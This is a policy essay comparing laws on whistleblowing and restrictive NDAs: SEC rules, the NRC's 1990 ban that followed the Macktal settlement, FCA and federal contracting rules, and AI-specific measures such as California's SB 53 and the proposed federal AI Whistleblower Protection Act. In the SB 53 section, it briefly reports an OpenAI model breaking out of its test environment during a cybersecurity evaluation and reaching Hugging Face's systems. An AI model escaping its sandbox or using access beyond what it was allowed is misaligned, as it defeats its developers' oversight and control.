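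| Contract that sends retaliation claims to private arbitration | Courts have enforced these for Dodd-Frank claims | Void for Sarbanes-Oxley claims |
| Anonymous channel to the board's audit committee | Not required | Required for complaints about accounting and auditing |
| Retaliation for reporting a hazard about which nobody was misled | No claim under either Act | Same |

The third row matters most in practice, because many employees tell a manager first. After *Digital Realty*, an employee of a private company who does that and is fired before reporting to the SEC has no Dodd-Frank claim. At a listed company, she can file a Sarbanes-Oxley claim with the Labor Department, but only within 180 days. The Supreme Court made these claims somewhat easier to win in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), when it held that employees need not prove that their employer meant to retaliate. Sarbanes-Oxley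 also covers reports of wire fraud, which could include lying to customers about safety tests to win a contract, although some courts have required a connection to shareholders.

Sarbanes-Oxley also prevents any agreement, policy or condition of employment from waiving an employee's rights under its retaliation section. An engineer fired for reporting fraud could therefore still sue, even if her contract had waived that right in advance. The effect on an ordinary NDA is less certain, because the section protects employees from punishment at work, and a company could argue that suing a former employee for breach of contract is not punishment at work.

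Listing also makes a company's main statements to investors public, so staff such as the testing engineer could compare them with what they see at work instead of guessing what investors had heard. Anthropic's filing includes 90 pages of risks and a warning that the company's products could pose "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). An employee who knows that a specific factual claim in such a filing is false has a much clearer route to the SEC than she would at a private company.

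The same warnings make it harder for the biosecurity engineer to show fraud. A company that has told investors its products might threaten humanity can argue that it warned them about dangerous models. But in a 2021 case about Google's parent company, Alphabet, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. So if a filing warns that models *might* help someone make a weapon, the engineer may have a securities violation to report if she knows that one already has, but probably not if she has only found that one could.

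## Nuclear licences and other permissions that bar such agreements

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, forbids agreements that would discourage an engineer at a plant from reporting a hazard. She doesn't have to show that anyone misled investors or broke a law. Every NRC licence is subject to the agency's rules, so the ban works as a licence condition, a duty attached to a permission to operate. A breach can bring a fine or even the loss of the licence.

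The NRC adopted the ban in 1990 because of a settlement with one electrician, in which it had at first found nothing illegal.

### Macktal's settlement

Joseph Macktal joined the construction company Brown & Root in January 1985 and worked at Comanche Peak, a nuclear plant it was building in Texas. *Shackling the Secretary's Hands* (Dade, 1992) recounts that Macktal took safety concerns to the company's in-house investigators over four months. In January 1986 Brown & Root warned him in writing about absenteeism. The next day he wrote to his supervisor that the company was harassing him for reporting safety problems, and asked to stop work until the authorities had dealt with the matter. Brown & Root treated his letter as a resignation and escorted him off the site.

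A month later Macktal complained to the Labor Department under section 210 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which protects nuclear workers from retaliation for raising safety concerns. The two sides settled in January 1987 for $35,000. Macktal received $15,000 and his lawyers $20,000, according to The Post-Standard's *NRC Did Not Object to Contractor Buying Whistle-Blower's Silence* (1989).

Paragraph 3 of the settlement barred Macktal from appearing voluntarily as a witness or a party before the NRC's licensing board. If he was subpoenaed, he had to tell Brown & Root immediately and take all reasonable steps to avoid testifying, according to Taylor (1990), in *Completed OI Investigation Regarding Alleged Improprieties by Brown & Root*.

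Brown & Root said it had only wanted to avoid fighting Macktal's Labor Department complaint again in another forum. It added that he had had ample opportunity to tell the NRC what he knew before he signed (Burns, 1989, *Workers paid not to testify*). A company can reasonably ask not to fight the same dismissal twice, but paragraph 3 covered testimony about the plant's safety as well as his dismissal. By then, the only issue left in the licence hearings was quality control, which was the subject of Macktal's complaints.

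Brown & Root belonged to the oil services company Halliburton, which merged it with the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg in 1998. The combined business is now KBR, whose witness form led to the SEC's first case over restrictive wording.

### The NRC's first view

In July 1988 the last group opposing the plant's licence, the Citizens Association for Sound Energy, settled with the owner, Texas Utilities, and the hearings ended. Texas Utilities also agreed to try to settle whistleblowers' claims for up to $5.5 million in total. When this became public, Macktal told reporters that his own settlement had been forced on him and that he had safety concerns he had never reported to the authorities. He later blamed pressure from his own lawyers. A second citizens' group used his affidavit to try to reopen the hearings.

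The NRC turned the group down in December 1988. The commissioners wrote of Macktal's settlement that "we do not see a violation of federal law or NRC regulation". They reasoned that he could still take his concerns to NRC staff, even if he couldn't volunteer to testify. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1989), dated April 20, withdrew their comment on whether the settlement was legal, because the Labor Department was considering that question. The commissioners still maintained that the settlement left him free to talk to the staff.

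The commissioners had a point, since a worker can reveal as much in a private conversation with an inspector as in testimony. But NRC staff decide for themselves what to do with a private tip, whereas in a hearing the plant's opponents can question the witness and a licensing board has to rule on the evidence. Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy, which later commented on the NRC's rule, pointed out that opponents could lose their right to a hearing on a safety issue if the one worker who knew about it could not take part. An electrician who has promised to resist a subpoena may also not realize that he is still allowed to phone an inspector.

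### The Senate inquiry

A Senate subcommittee, which was investigating by the spring of 1989, found a second settlement at Comanche Peak. The engineering contractor Gibbs & Hill had paid $30,000 to an employee, Lorenzo Polizzi, who then could not volunteer to testify. The subcommittee's chairman, John Breaux, said that paying witnesses to withhold testimony turned licensing "into a sham". He also worried that the agreements restricted employees' ability to give information to the NRC (Korosec, 1989, *Senate panel to study Comanche Peak pacts*).

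On April 27, a week after the commissioners' second order and a week before the subcommittee's hearing, the NRC wrote to every nuclear utility and to the industry's main suppliers. It called such restrictions unacceptable and told the companies to search their agreements for them and report any they found. An NRC spokesman conceded that the agency had "backed off a little" from its first position.

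By June 1989, Macktal had a new lawyer, Stephen Kohn, who would write to the SEC about OpenAI 35 years later. When the NRC subpoenaed Macktal that month, he refused to testify unless the interview was confidential, took place in Washington and came with 30 days' notice. A federal court ordered him to appear, and he spoke to the NRC that September. Taylor reported that he raised no new safety issues and that investigators found no illegal conduct by Brown & Root. Macktal also admitted that he had withheld information from NRC staff in 1986, before he signed anything.

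The case that led to the rule is weak evidence that such clauses hide dangers, since the witness had nothing new to report. But the NRC needed an investigation and a court order to learn that, so the case is better evidence that a regulator can't tell whether a clause is hiding a danger.

### From the proposal to the final rule

The NRC published its proposal in July 1989. The file on the rule, the NRC's *Preserving the Free Flow of Information to the Commission* (1989), contains the proposal, the comments and the final rule of March 1990. The final rule protected more kinds of report than the proposal but required much less paperwork.

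| | Proposal, July 1989 | Final rule, March 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the ban | Licence holders must make sure that neither they nor their contractors impose such terms | No employment agreement may contain such terms |
| What staff may report | Possible violations | Possible violations and other matters the NRC regulates |
| Complaints against contractors | Contractors must tell the licence holder about each section 210 complaint | No such duty |
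| Contractors' settlements | The licence holder must review them before anyone signs | No such duty |
| Written procedures | Required within 60 days | Licence holders choose how to comply |

Of the 43 comments on the proposal, 36 opposed it and seven wanted changes. Most of the practical complaints were about contractors. Hospitals, which hold NRC licences because they use radioactive materials, didn't want to supervise the employment disputes of every company they hired. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had thousands of contracts related to its nuclear plants. The NRC dropped the duty to monitor contractors, but it still holds licensees responsible if a contractor breaks the rule on licensed work.

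The nuclear industry's trade body at first argued that a single case couldn't justify a rule. It withdrew this argument in December 1989, after learning that companies had found 18 agreements that might restrict staff. These included settlements of both section 210 complaints and ordinary lawsuits, so the NRC applied the rule to all agreements affecting employment. Eighteen is a small number for a whole industry, but the NRC had asked companies to search their own files, and some had not finished.

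Commissioner Thomas Roberts had a more basic objection. He thought an agreement was lawful if it left the employee some way to bring safety information to the NRC, and that employees should be free to bargain away other ways of doing so. He expected the rule to cause needless litigation. Another argument for his position is that a promise not to testify is worth money to the employer, so banning it may leave employees with smaller settlements. But people living near the plant also have an interest in the testimony and have no say in the agreement.

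The NRC answered that it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to write guidance that separated good restrictions from bad ones, so it banned them all. Even a partial restriction might have failed. On the day the NRC published its proposal, the Secretary of Labor refused to enforce the part of Polizzi's settlement that barred him from testifying voluntarily, even though the settlement let him take all his safety concerns to the NRC.

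The NRC also considered requiring a carve-out in every agreement, and commenters split four to four. It decided against the requirement, partly because the carve-out in Polizzi's agreement had not fixed the restriction next to it, and partly because employers already had to display a poster, NRC Form 3, explaining the right to report. But Polizzi's agreement shows only that a carve-out isn't enough by itself, and former employees no longer see the poster, though they may still have the agreement.

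Commissioner James Curtiss supported the final rule reluctantly because he saw no logical limit to it. If the NRC needs information from everyone, he argued, it shouldn't matter whether the person who signed the agreement was an employee. The rule still covers only agreements affecting employment, so it wouldn't apply to a settlement that required a citizens' group to keep quiet. The SEC's rule also protects people who aren't employees, such as the investors in *Collector's Coffee*.

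### What the nuclear rule adds

Under 10 CFR 50.7(f), which covers reactors, an employment agreement may not contain any provision that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" an employee from taking part in protected activity. That includes giving the NRC information about possible violations or other matters within its responsibilities. The NRC put the same wording into its rules for radioactive materials, uranium, nuclear waste and spent fuel, and later extended the ban to the newer licensing process for reactors.

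The phrase "other matters" would have covered a report from the biosecurity engineer who finds a dangerous model but no securities violation. If she worked at a nuclear plant and found a hazard that no rule addressed, her employer couldn't use a contract to keep her from telling the NRC, provided the NRC regulates that kind of hazard. She wouldn't need to know what anyone had told investors.

The NRC also avoids two arguments that remain open under Rule 21F-17, where the SEC has to argue that wording alone can "impede" a report and that asking someone to sign is an "action". The NRC's rule bars terms that "discourage" reporting, so the agency doesn't need to show that the employer did anything beyond including such a term, that anyone stayed silent or that the employer meant them to.

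In 1992 Congress extended section 210, now section 211, to workers who raise concerns with their employer, and the following year the NRC added the words "or to his or her employer" to its rule. The SEC's rule, by contrast, covers only contact with SEC staff. Internal reports matter at a nuclear plant because managers can usually fix a fault faster than the NRC can. The definition of protected activity also includes testifying before Congress and in some federal and state proceedings.

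Some companies feared that the NRC's rule would override their confidentiality agreements on trade secrets. The NRC replied that employers should do no more than require staff to tell the agency that information may be proprietary, so that the agency can prevent improper publication. Staff then don't have to decide which secrets the law lets them reveal, which makes this approach much easier to follow than OpenAI's current policy, which forbids staff to take documents out of its systems "unless protected by law".

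The NRC refused to ban restrictions on talking to anyone else, so the rule doesn't protect a conversation with a journalist. The rule also doesn't expressly void the clauses it forbids. Someone whose employer sued her over such a clause would have to rely on the public-policy doctrine, but she would have a strong case because the regulation forbids the clause outright.

### What happened to the existing agreements

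A ban on new agreements doesn't help people who have already signed one. The NRC's letter of April 1989 therefore told companies to notify current and former employees that they could come to the NRC at any time and that nobody would enforce the restrictions in their agreements. Companies also had to send the agreements to the NRC, which checked them itself.

The NRC (1992) reports that it then sent a certified letter to each person whose agreement might be restrictive, except for three, including Macktal, with whom it was already in contact. The letter told people to disregard any limit on talking to the NRC and asked whether the agreement had kept them from raising a safety issue. Former employees of OpenAI had to decide whether an email from the company was enough to free them. A letter from the regulator is more convincing, and 18 agreements would have required few letters.

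The NRC's question was good because the answers could show how often such clauses deter reports. The agency doesn't appear to have published the answers.

Macktal's own settlement took much longer to undo. In November 1989 the Secretary of Labor struck out paragraph 3 but upheld the rest. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Secretary could accept or reject a settlement but couldn't rewrite it without both sides' consent, as Dade explains.

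Brown & Root then asked the Labor Department to approve the whole document. It argued that paragraph 3 no longer mattered, because Macktal had told the authorities everything he knew and the company had waived its right to stop him from talking to the NRC. Labor Secretary Robert Reich refused in *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993). He said that calling the paragraph unenforceable was "no more than a prediction" of what a court might do. The company's waiver might not cover other agencies or bind the other companies named in the settlement.

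Reich also worried that if he approved a settlement containing such a clause, other whistleblowers might conclude that the clause was legitimate, since they couldn't be expected to know "the subtle nuances of this case". This chilling effect explains why an agency might reject wording that nobody intends to enforce.

Macktal had wanted to escape the settlement, but after the whole of it was rejected, he still had to prove his retaliation claim, nearly eight years after he lost his job. In 1999 the Fifth Circuit upheld a decision against him. An employee who was happy with the money would be worse off if a regulator cancelled the entire agreement over one clause. A law that voids only the clause avoids this problem.

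### Enforcement since 1990

The NRC checks some settlements before they take effect. Since 2004 it has offered mediation to workers who say a company retaliated against them for raising safety concerns. If the two sides reach a settlement, the NRC reviews it for restrictions that break its rule before closing the case. An ordinary severance agreement involves no complaint to the NRC, so the agency normally doesn't review it.

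That is probably how Holtec International, which owns the closed Indian Point nuclear plant in New York, came to use forbidden wording for at least 17 months. Between July 2022 and December 2023, at least seven unionized employees signed severance agreements that discouraged them from testifying in proceedings that could damage the company, according to Zambito (2024), in *Feds*. The agreements also required them to tell Holtec about any contact from a government agency. The NRC cited the company in May 2024.

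The Holtec clause restricted voluntary testimony, much as Macktal's had 35 years earlier. The NRC found no evidence that the clause had stopped anyone from reporting, but said the wording appeared to be "ingrained in corporate documents" at other Holtec sites. Holtec said it had corrected future agreements. Zambito does not mention a fine or a notice to the people who had already signed.

It's hard to say how often the NRC takes such action. Holtec's is the only easily found recent citation over the wording of an agreement, which could mean that the rule works or that the NRC seldom looks. The agency does impose large penalties for retaliation. In 2020, for example, it imposed a $606,942 penalty on the Tennessee Valley Authority under other parts of the same regulation, over its treatment of employees rather than the agreements they had signed.

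The NRC can also modify, suspend or revoke a licence, but this threat is not very believable when the offence is a badly worded severance agreement. Shutting down a working reactor would cost far more than the offence seems to deserve, and at a closed plant such as Indian Point someone still has to look after the spent fuel. The NRC has more leverage over a company that is waiting for a licence, as Texas Utilities was in 1989, when it had a nearly finished reactor that it couldn't run. A regulator could check an applicant's agreements at that stage, when a delay of a few weeks would be expensive but harmless.

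The NRC has had trouble with its own agreements too. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 requires federal agencies' NDAs to include a statement preserving employees' right to report wrongdoing. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024) found that the NRC had left the statement out of a security form and had no policy to ensure that its offices included it. The agency was also unable to enforce its agreements on classified information against more than 1,800 employees who had joined before July 2013.

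The sanction in that Act is unusual because an employer that omits the carve-out can lose the use of the whole NDA without any official having to discover the mistake and decide on a fine. This gives a careful employer a strong reason to check its forms, though it evidently did not have that effect on the NRC.

### Banks and government contractors

Two other permissions come with similar conditions. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorizes financial firms and regulates the settlements that larger banks and insurers sign with their workers. US government contracts ban restrictive agreements, and the government can refuse to award a contract much as it can refuse a licence.

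| Rule | Who must obey it | Reports it protects | Carve-out required? | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC's Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible securities violations, to SEC staff | No | Usually a fine |
| NRC's 10 CFR 50.7(f) | Licence holders, applicants and their contractors | Nuclear safety and security matters, to the NRC or the employer | No | Loss of the licence |
| FCA's settlement rule | Larger banks and insurers | Anything that UK law treats as a protected disclosure | Yes | Loss of authorization |
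| US contracting clause | Federal contractors | Waste, fraud or abuse on a government contract, to federal investigators | No | Loss of government funds |

Since September 2016, the FCA has required firms to include a term in every settlement agreement making clear that nothing in the agreement prevents the worker from making a protected disclosure. The FCA supplies suitable wording. It also tells firms not to ask workers to declare that they have made no such disclosure or that they know of nothing they could disclose. The SEC fined D. E. Shaw for requiring workers to declare that they had made no such disclosure.

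UK employment law already voids a term that would prevent a protected disclosure, so the FCA's carve-out gives workers few new rights, but it lets them read about the right in the document they are about to sign. The right is also broad, because UK law protects some reports of danger to health and safety as well as reports of crime. The FCA's rule covers only settlements, so it doesn't require a carve-out in the NDA that a new employee signs.

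The FCA says that mistreating a whistleblower could call into question whether a firm is fit to be authorised. In practice it has acted against individuals. In 2018 the FCA and the Bank of England's regulatory arm fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. There appears to be no public record of a fine over the wording of a settlement.

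The KBR case probably contributed to the American contracting ban. A whistleblower's lawsuit over KBR's military contracts in Iraq made the company's witness form widely known in 2014. That December, Congress barred agencies from giving contract money to companies whose confidentiality agreements restrict reports of waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. Since January 2017, a government-wide rule has put the ban into contracts. Companies that bid for a contract must state that they don't use such agreements, and the winner must impose the same ban on its subcontractors.

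A contractor must also tell its current employees that any earlier restriction of this kind no longer applies. The SEC usually reaches such employees only after it has brought a case. The requirement does not cover former employees. The clause also protects only reports about the government's own contract. It would protect an engineer at an aircraft maker who told investigators that the company had overcharged the Air Force, but not one who reported a danger in an airliner the government hadn't bought.

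## What whistleblower laws that cover AI staff say about such agreements

The NRC can ban restrictive agreements because nobody may run a nuclear plant without its licence. No American agency licenses advanced AI in this way, so staff at AI companies depend on whistleblower laws. These laws deal mainly with retaliation, and most have only a sentence or two about contracts. Those sentences are especially important to the biosecurity engineer, who found a dangerous model but no violation of law, because the SEC's rule doesn't protect her report.

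### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

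Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making certain reports. This applies when the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the law's safety and transparency duties, or that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

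SB 53's main advance is that it covers contracts. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects all employees who report violations of law, bans only rules, regulations and policies that prevent reports. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, points out that companies can neutralize a whistleblower statute through agreements that staff sign. SB 53 closes that gap for covered employees, and it also bars contracts that prevent them from making a report under section 1102.5. Other employees would have to argue that a standard NDA is a "policy", or rely on the public-policy doctrine.

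The word "prevents" in SB 53 is narrower than the SEC's "impede" or the NRC's "discourage". A promise of total silence or a duty to get the company's consent first prevents a report, but a duty to notify the company only makes reporting riskier. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally, which would help an employee challenging a notice clause, but a judge might still think the legislature chose a narrow word on purpose.

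SB 53 doesn't expressly void the clauses it forbids, but a court should refuse to enforce them because California's Civil Code treats a contract term as unlawful if it contradicts an express provision of law. The ban on enforcing such contracts also covers agreements made before 2026. But the separate ban on contracts that prevent section 1102.5 reports covers only "entering into" them, so it doesn't apply to earlier agreements.

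Another weakness of SB 53 is that it doesn't mention former employees. People usually sign a separation agreement while they still work for the company, so the ban should apply to the signing. It's less clear whether the ban stops the company from enforcing the agreement two years later.

### Who is covered, and how much danger is enough

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, if the theft causes harm. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the definition could therefore cover anyone who works on information security, or it could cover only the few people who study catastrophic risks. LawAI expects it to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety. The definition excludes contractors,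 although AI companies often use them to test models.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- Give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
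- Carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- Evade the control of its developer or user.

LawAI notes that under this wording, a risk of 49 deaths is too small to report. A cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help doesn't count either, however large. Sayidali and colleagues describe a recent case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this could have described it as a model evading its developer's control, but would have struggled to show a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

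Covered employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. It also finds it odd that employees can't report a catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports.

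An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover her lawyer's fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. She can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, and the court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when it decides. This is useful because it lets the judge consider people who haven't reported anything.

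LawAI puts the maximum fine for violating California's whistleblower protections at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency duties. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either with a workplace notice or in writing every year, but former employees would see neither.

### Did the late amendments empty the protection?

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and every employee. According to the nonprofit newsroom SF Public Press, amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025, narrowed who could report and what they could report. A California Assembly committee analysis from that month confirms that the bill no longer protected contractors and that its maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

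Some early supporters were disappointed. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, said the narrower definition threatened transparency. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a watchdog group, said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage.

SF Public Press goes further and concludes that SB 53 protects people only after harm has occurred, unless they predict a catastrophe. But protecting people who predict a catastrophe is most of the provision's purpose. A covered employee may report a danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk", and a risk exists before anyone is hurt. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but that definition determines which employees are covered and which incidents a company must report, not what a covered employee may report. Rosenberg's objection is also a little too strong,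 since the employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief.

The critics are right to object that SB 53 excludes some staff. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, replied that protecting too many people would lead more of them to abuse the protection, and that the companies had legitimate worries about trade secrets and bad publicity. This would be a good argument against protecting leaks to the press, but it's much weaker against protecting reports to officials, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and requires the attorney general to weigh the risk to trade secrets before passing the reports on. The legislature could have treated contractors' reports the same way.

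State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the newsroom that he couldn't recall the details of the amendments. He defended the law as a bold step because it covers safety practices that break no law, though the NRC's rule has covered such practices since 1990.

The amendments weakened protections for staff less than they might have, because SB 53 also imposed new legal duties, and staff can report violations of them. LawAI explains that section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. A software engineer outside the safety team could therefore tell the attorney general that her company had lied about catastrophic risk or ignored its own framework. The narrow definition of a covered employee matters most when someone wants to report a danger that involves no violation of law.

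Federal action could weaken SB 53. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body, so secrecy terms in a defence contract might override its ban. SF Public Press reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final amendments on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it closer to SB 53. The attorney general and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the act, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

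The RAISE Act doesn't appear to ban restrictive contracts as SB 53 does. SF Public Press reported in December 2025 that New York would rely on its existing whistleblower law instead. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, an unofficial summary of the 2026 changes, lists employee protections for reporting safety concerns, but its brief entry mentions no rule about contracts.

The existing law, section 740 of New York's Labor Law, is broader than SB 53 in most respects. It protects current and former employees, and individual contractors, who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no threshold of 50 casualties, and LawAI notes that significant harm to one person is enough. An employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before reporting to a public body, but not if,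 for example, she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law forbids retaliation but doesn't void agreements that conflict with it. Someone sued by her employer under an NDA would have to argue that enforcing it violates public policy. A New York court could cite section 740 as the source of that policy, even if the danger she reported broke no other law. She would still have to wait for the court's decision, and no New York agency is responsible for checking employment contracts for clauses that deter reporting.

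### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its agreements in 2024, introduced a federal bill on May 15, 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, with no minimum size of model or company. They could report two kinds of problem:

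- An "AI violation", which means either a violation of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
- An "AI security vulnerability", which means a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.

They would need only a reasonable belief to take these concerns to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, or someone at the company with the authority to act.

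The bill addresses contracts in a single sentence near the end, which provides that the rights and remedies it creates "may not be waived or altered by any contract", including an agreement to go to arbitration first. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, read this as stopping an employer from enforcing an NDA against someone who has made a protected disclosure.

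That's probably the right reading. The bill bans discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment, which could cover suing a former employee or cancelling her equity. But it doesn't mention NDAs, and it protects only a "lawful act". An employer could argue that breaking a valid contract isn't lawful, and that the NDA waives none of the employee's rights against retaliation. A court should reject this argument because it would defeat the bill's purpose, but Congress could rule it out by adding a sentence.

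The employee would have to enforce the Act herself by complaining to the Labor Department, and she could sue in federal court if the department reached no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No official could penalize a company just for having a restrictive clause in its contracts.

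The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its health, education and labor committee. According to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill, which went to the House education and workforce committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee. Neither the original bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December.

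Another proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a part on whistleblowers. It was still a discussion draft in June.

### What critics want Congress to change

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but asked for three changes in August 2026. Their first complaint was that it helps only people who have already spoken up. They want a ban like the SEC's Rule 21F-17. Gitau and colleagues had drafted one in July 2026 that would forbid employers to impose, maintain or enforce any agreement that "could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict" protected activity.

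This wording is better than SB 53's because the test is how an employee would read the clause. "Maintaining" an agreement would also be a violation, which would give companies a reason to release people who signed years ago. But the draft doesn't require companies to notify them.

The second request was to protect outside testers whom the company doesn't pay. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays for the individual's work, so it wouldn't protect an academic who tests a model for free if the company cut off her access after an awkward finding. Gitau and colleagues point to a similar gap for staff of independent evaluation organizations. They would extend the bill to anyone whom a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

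The third request was to name the clawback of equity as a form of retaliation. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. If a court left equity out of "back pay", doubling the rest would give such an engineer only roughly her normal total pay for the period, and she could still lose the equity she had already earned.

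Gitau and colleagues also object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. A company could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had nothing to report. Their concern is reasonable, but the bill's reasonable-belief standard softens what they call a double burden of proof, because the employee would only have to prove that she reasonably thought the response was inadequate. Deleting the phrase would still be simpler.

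They would also add fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation of the ban on retaliation. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the maximum would be $5 million, 500 times California's. These fines would apply to contracts only if Congress put the new ban on restrictive agreements in the same subsection.

### The European rule

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to ensure that no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit the rights it grants. People who report under the directive do not violate any restriction on disclosing information, and are not liable for the disclosure, if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal a breach. An employee sued under an NDA can use this as a defense without having to argue that the lawsuit is retaliation. Member states must also penalize anyone who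 hinders or tries to hinder a report, which could include an employer that relies on a restrictive contract.

The directive protects far more people than the American laws. It covers former staff, job applicants, volunteers, shareholders, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. LawAI adds that the directive, unlike SB 53, protects whistleblowers' relatives, which would matter in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI.

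But the directive applies only to breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the EU AI Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026, added the Act to the list of those laws. Before then, the directive protected someone who reported a breach of the AI Act only if the same conduct also broke another law on the list, such as data protection rules. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, so for about eight months it invited reports from people whom the directive might not protect.

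The directive does not cover dangers that involve no breach of law. However, the AI Act requires developers that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include serious harm to public health and safety. An employee who reasonably believes that her company has ignored such a risk can therefore report a breach. The directive also covers conduct that technically follows the rules but defeats their purpose.

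Staff enforce these rights in national courts under their country's version of the directive. An engineer employed in Dublin or Paris can use them, but one employed in San Francisco probably can't, even if her company sells the model throughout Europe. Although she could report to the AI Office, her dispute with her employer would most likely fall under American law.

### UK law and the 2026 proposal

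Section 43J of the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any provision in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. The rest of the agreement survives, so a worker who reports keeps her settlement money. Joseph Macktal, by contrast, lost his whole settlement because of one clause.

The disclosure must be in the public interest, and the worker must reasonably believe that it tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One of these is that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". No law has to be broken and no minimum number of people has to be at risk.

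The word "likely" could make it harder for staff to claim protection when they report low-probability risks. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a breach of legal duty, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that it means more probable than not. Suppose an AI engineer thinks a model has a 5% chance of helping someone cause an epidemic. Her employer could say that harm isn't likely. She could reply that the Act's test is whether people are likely to be *endangered*, and that a 5% chance of an epidemic already endangers them. Her reading fits the wording better, but a tribunal would have to accept it.

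Protection also depends on whom the worker tells. She can report to her employer, or to a regulator on an official list if she reasonably believes that the matter falls within that regulator's remit and that her information is substantially true. The list appears to include no regulator for advanced AI. To report to a body that isn't on the list, she must meet stricter conditions, such as having already told her employer or fearing retaliation if she did. If she doesn't meet them, her disclosure isn't protected, and section 43J doesn't void the NDA.

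In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was bringing forward changes to restrict non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). Victims of crime or workplace harassment would be free to speak to anyone, even if they had signed an NDA, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026). Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director whose severance agreement keeps her from discussing her memoir, welcomed the plan that week but asked for a retrospective ban on NDAs, arguing that the public relies on "those silenced by contract" to warn it about AI.

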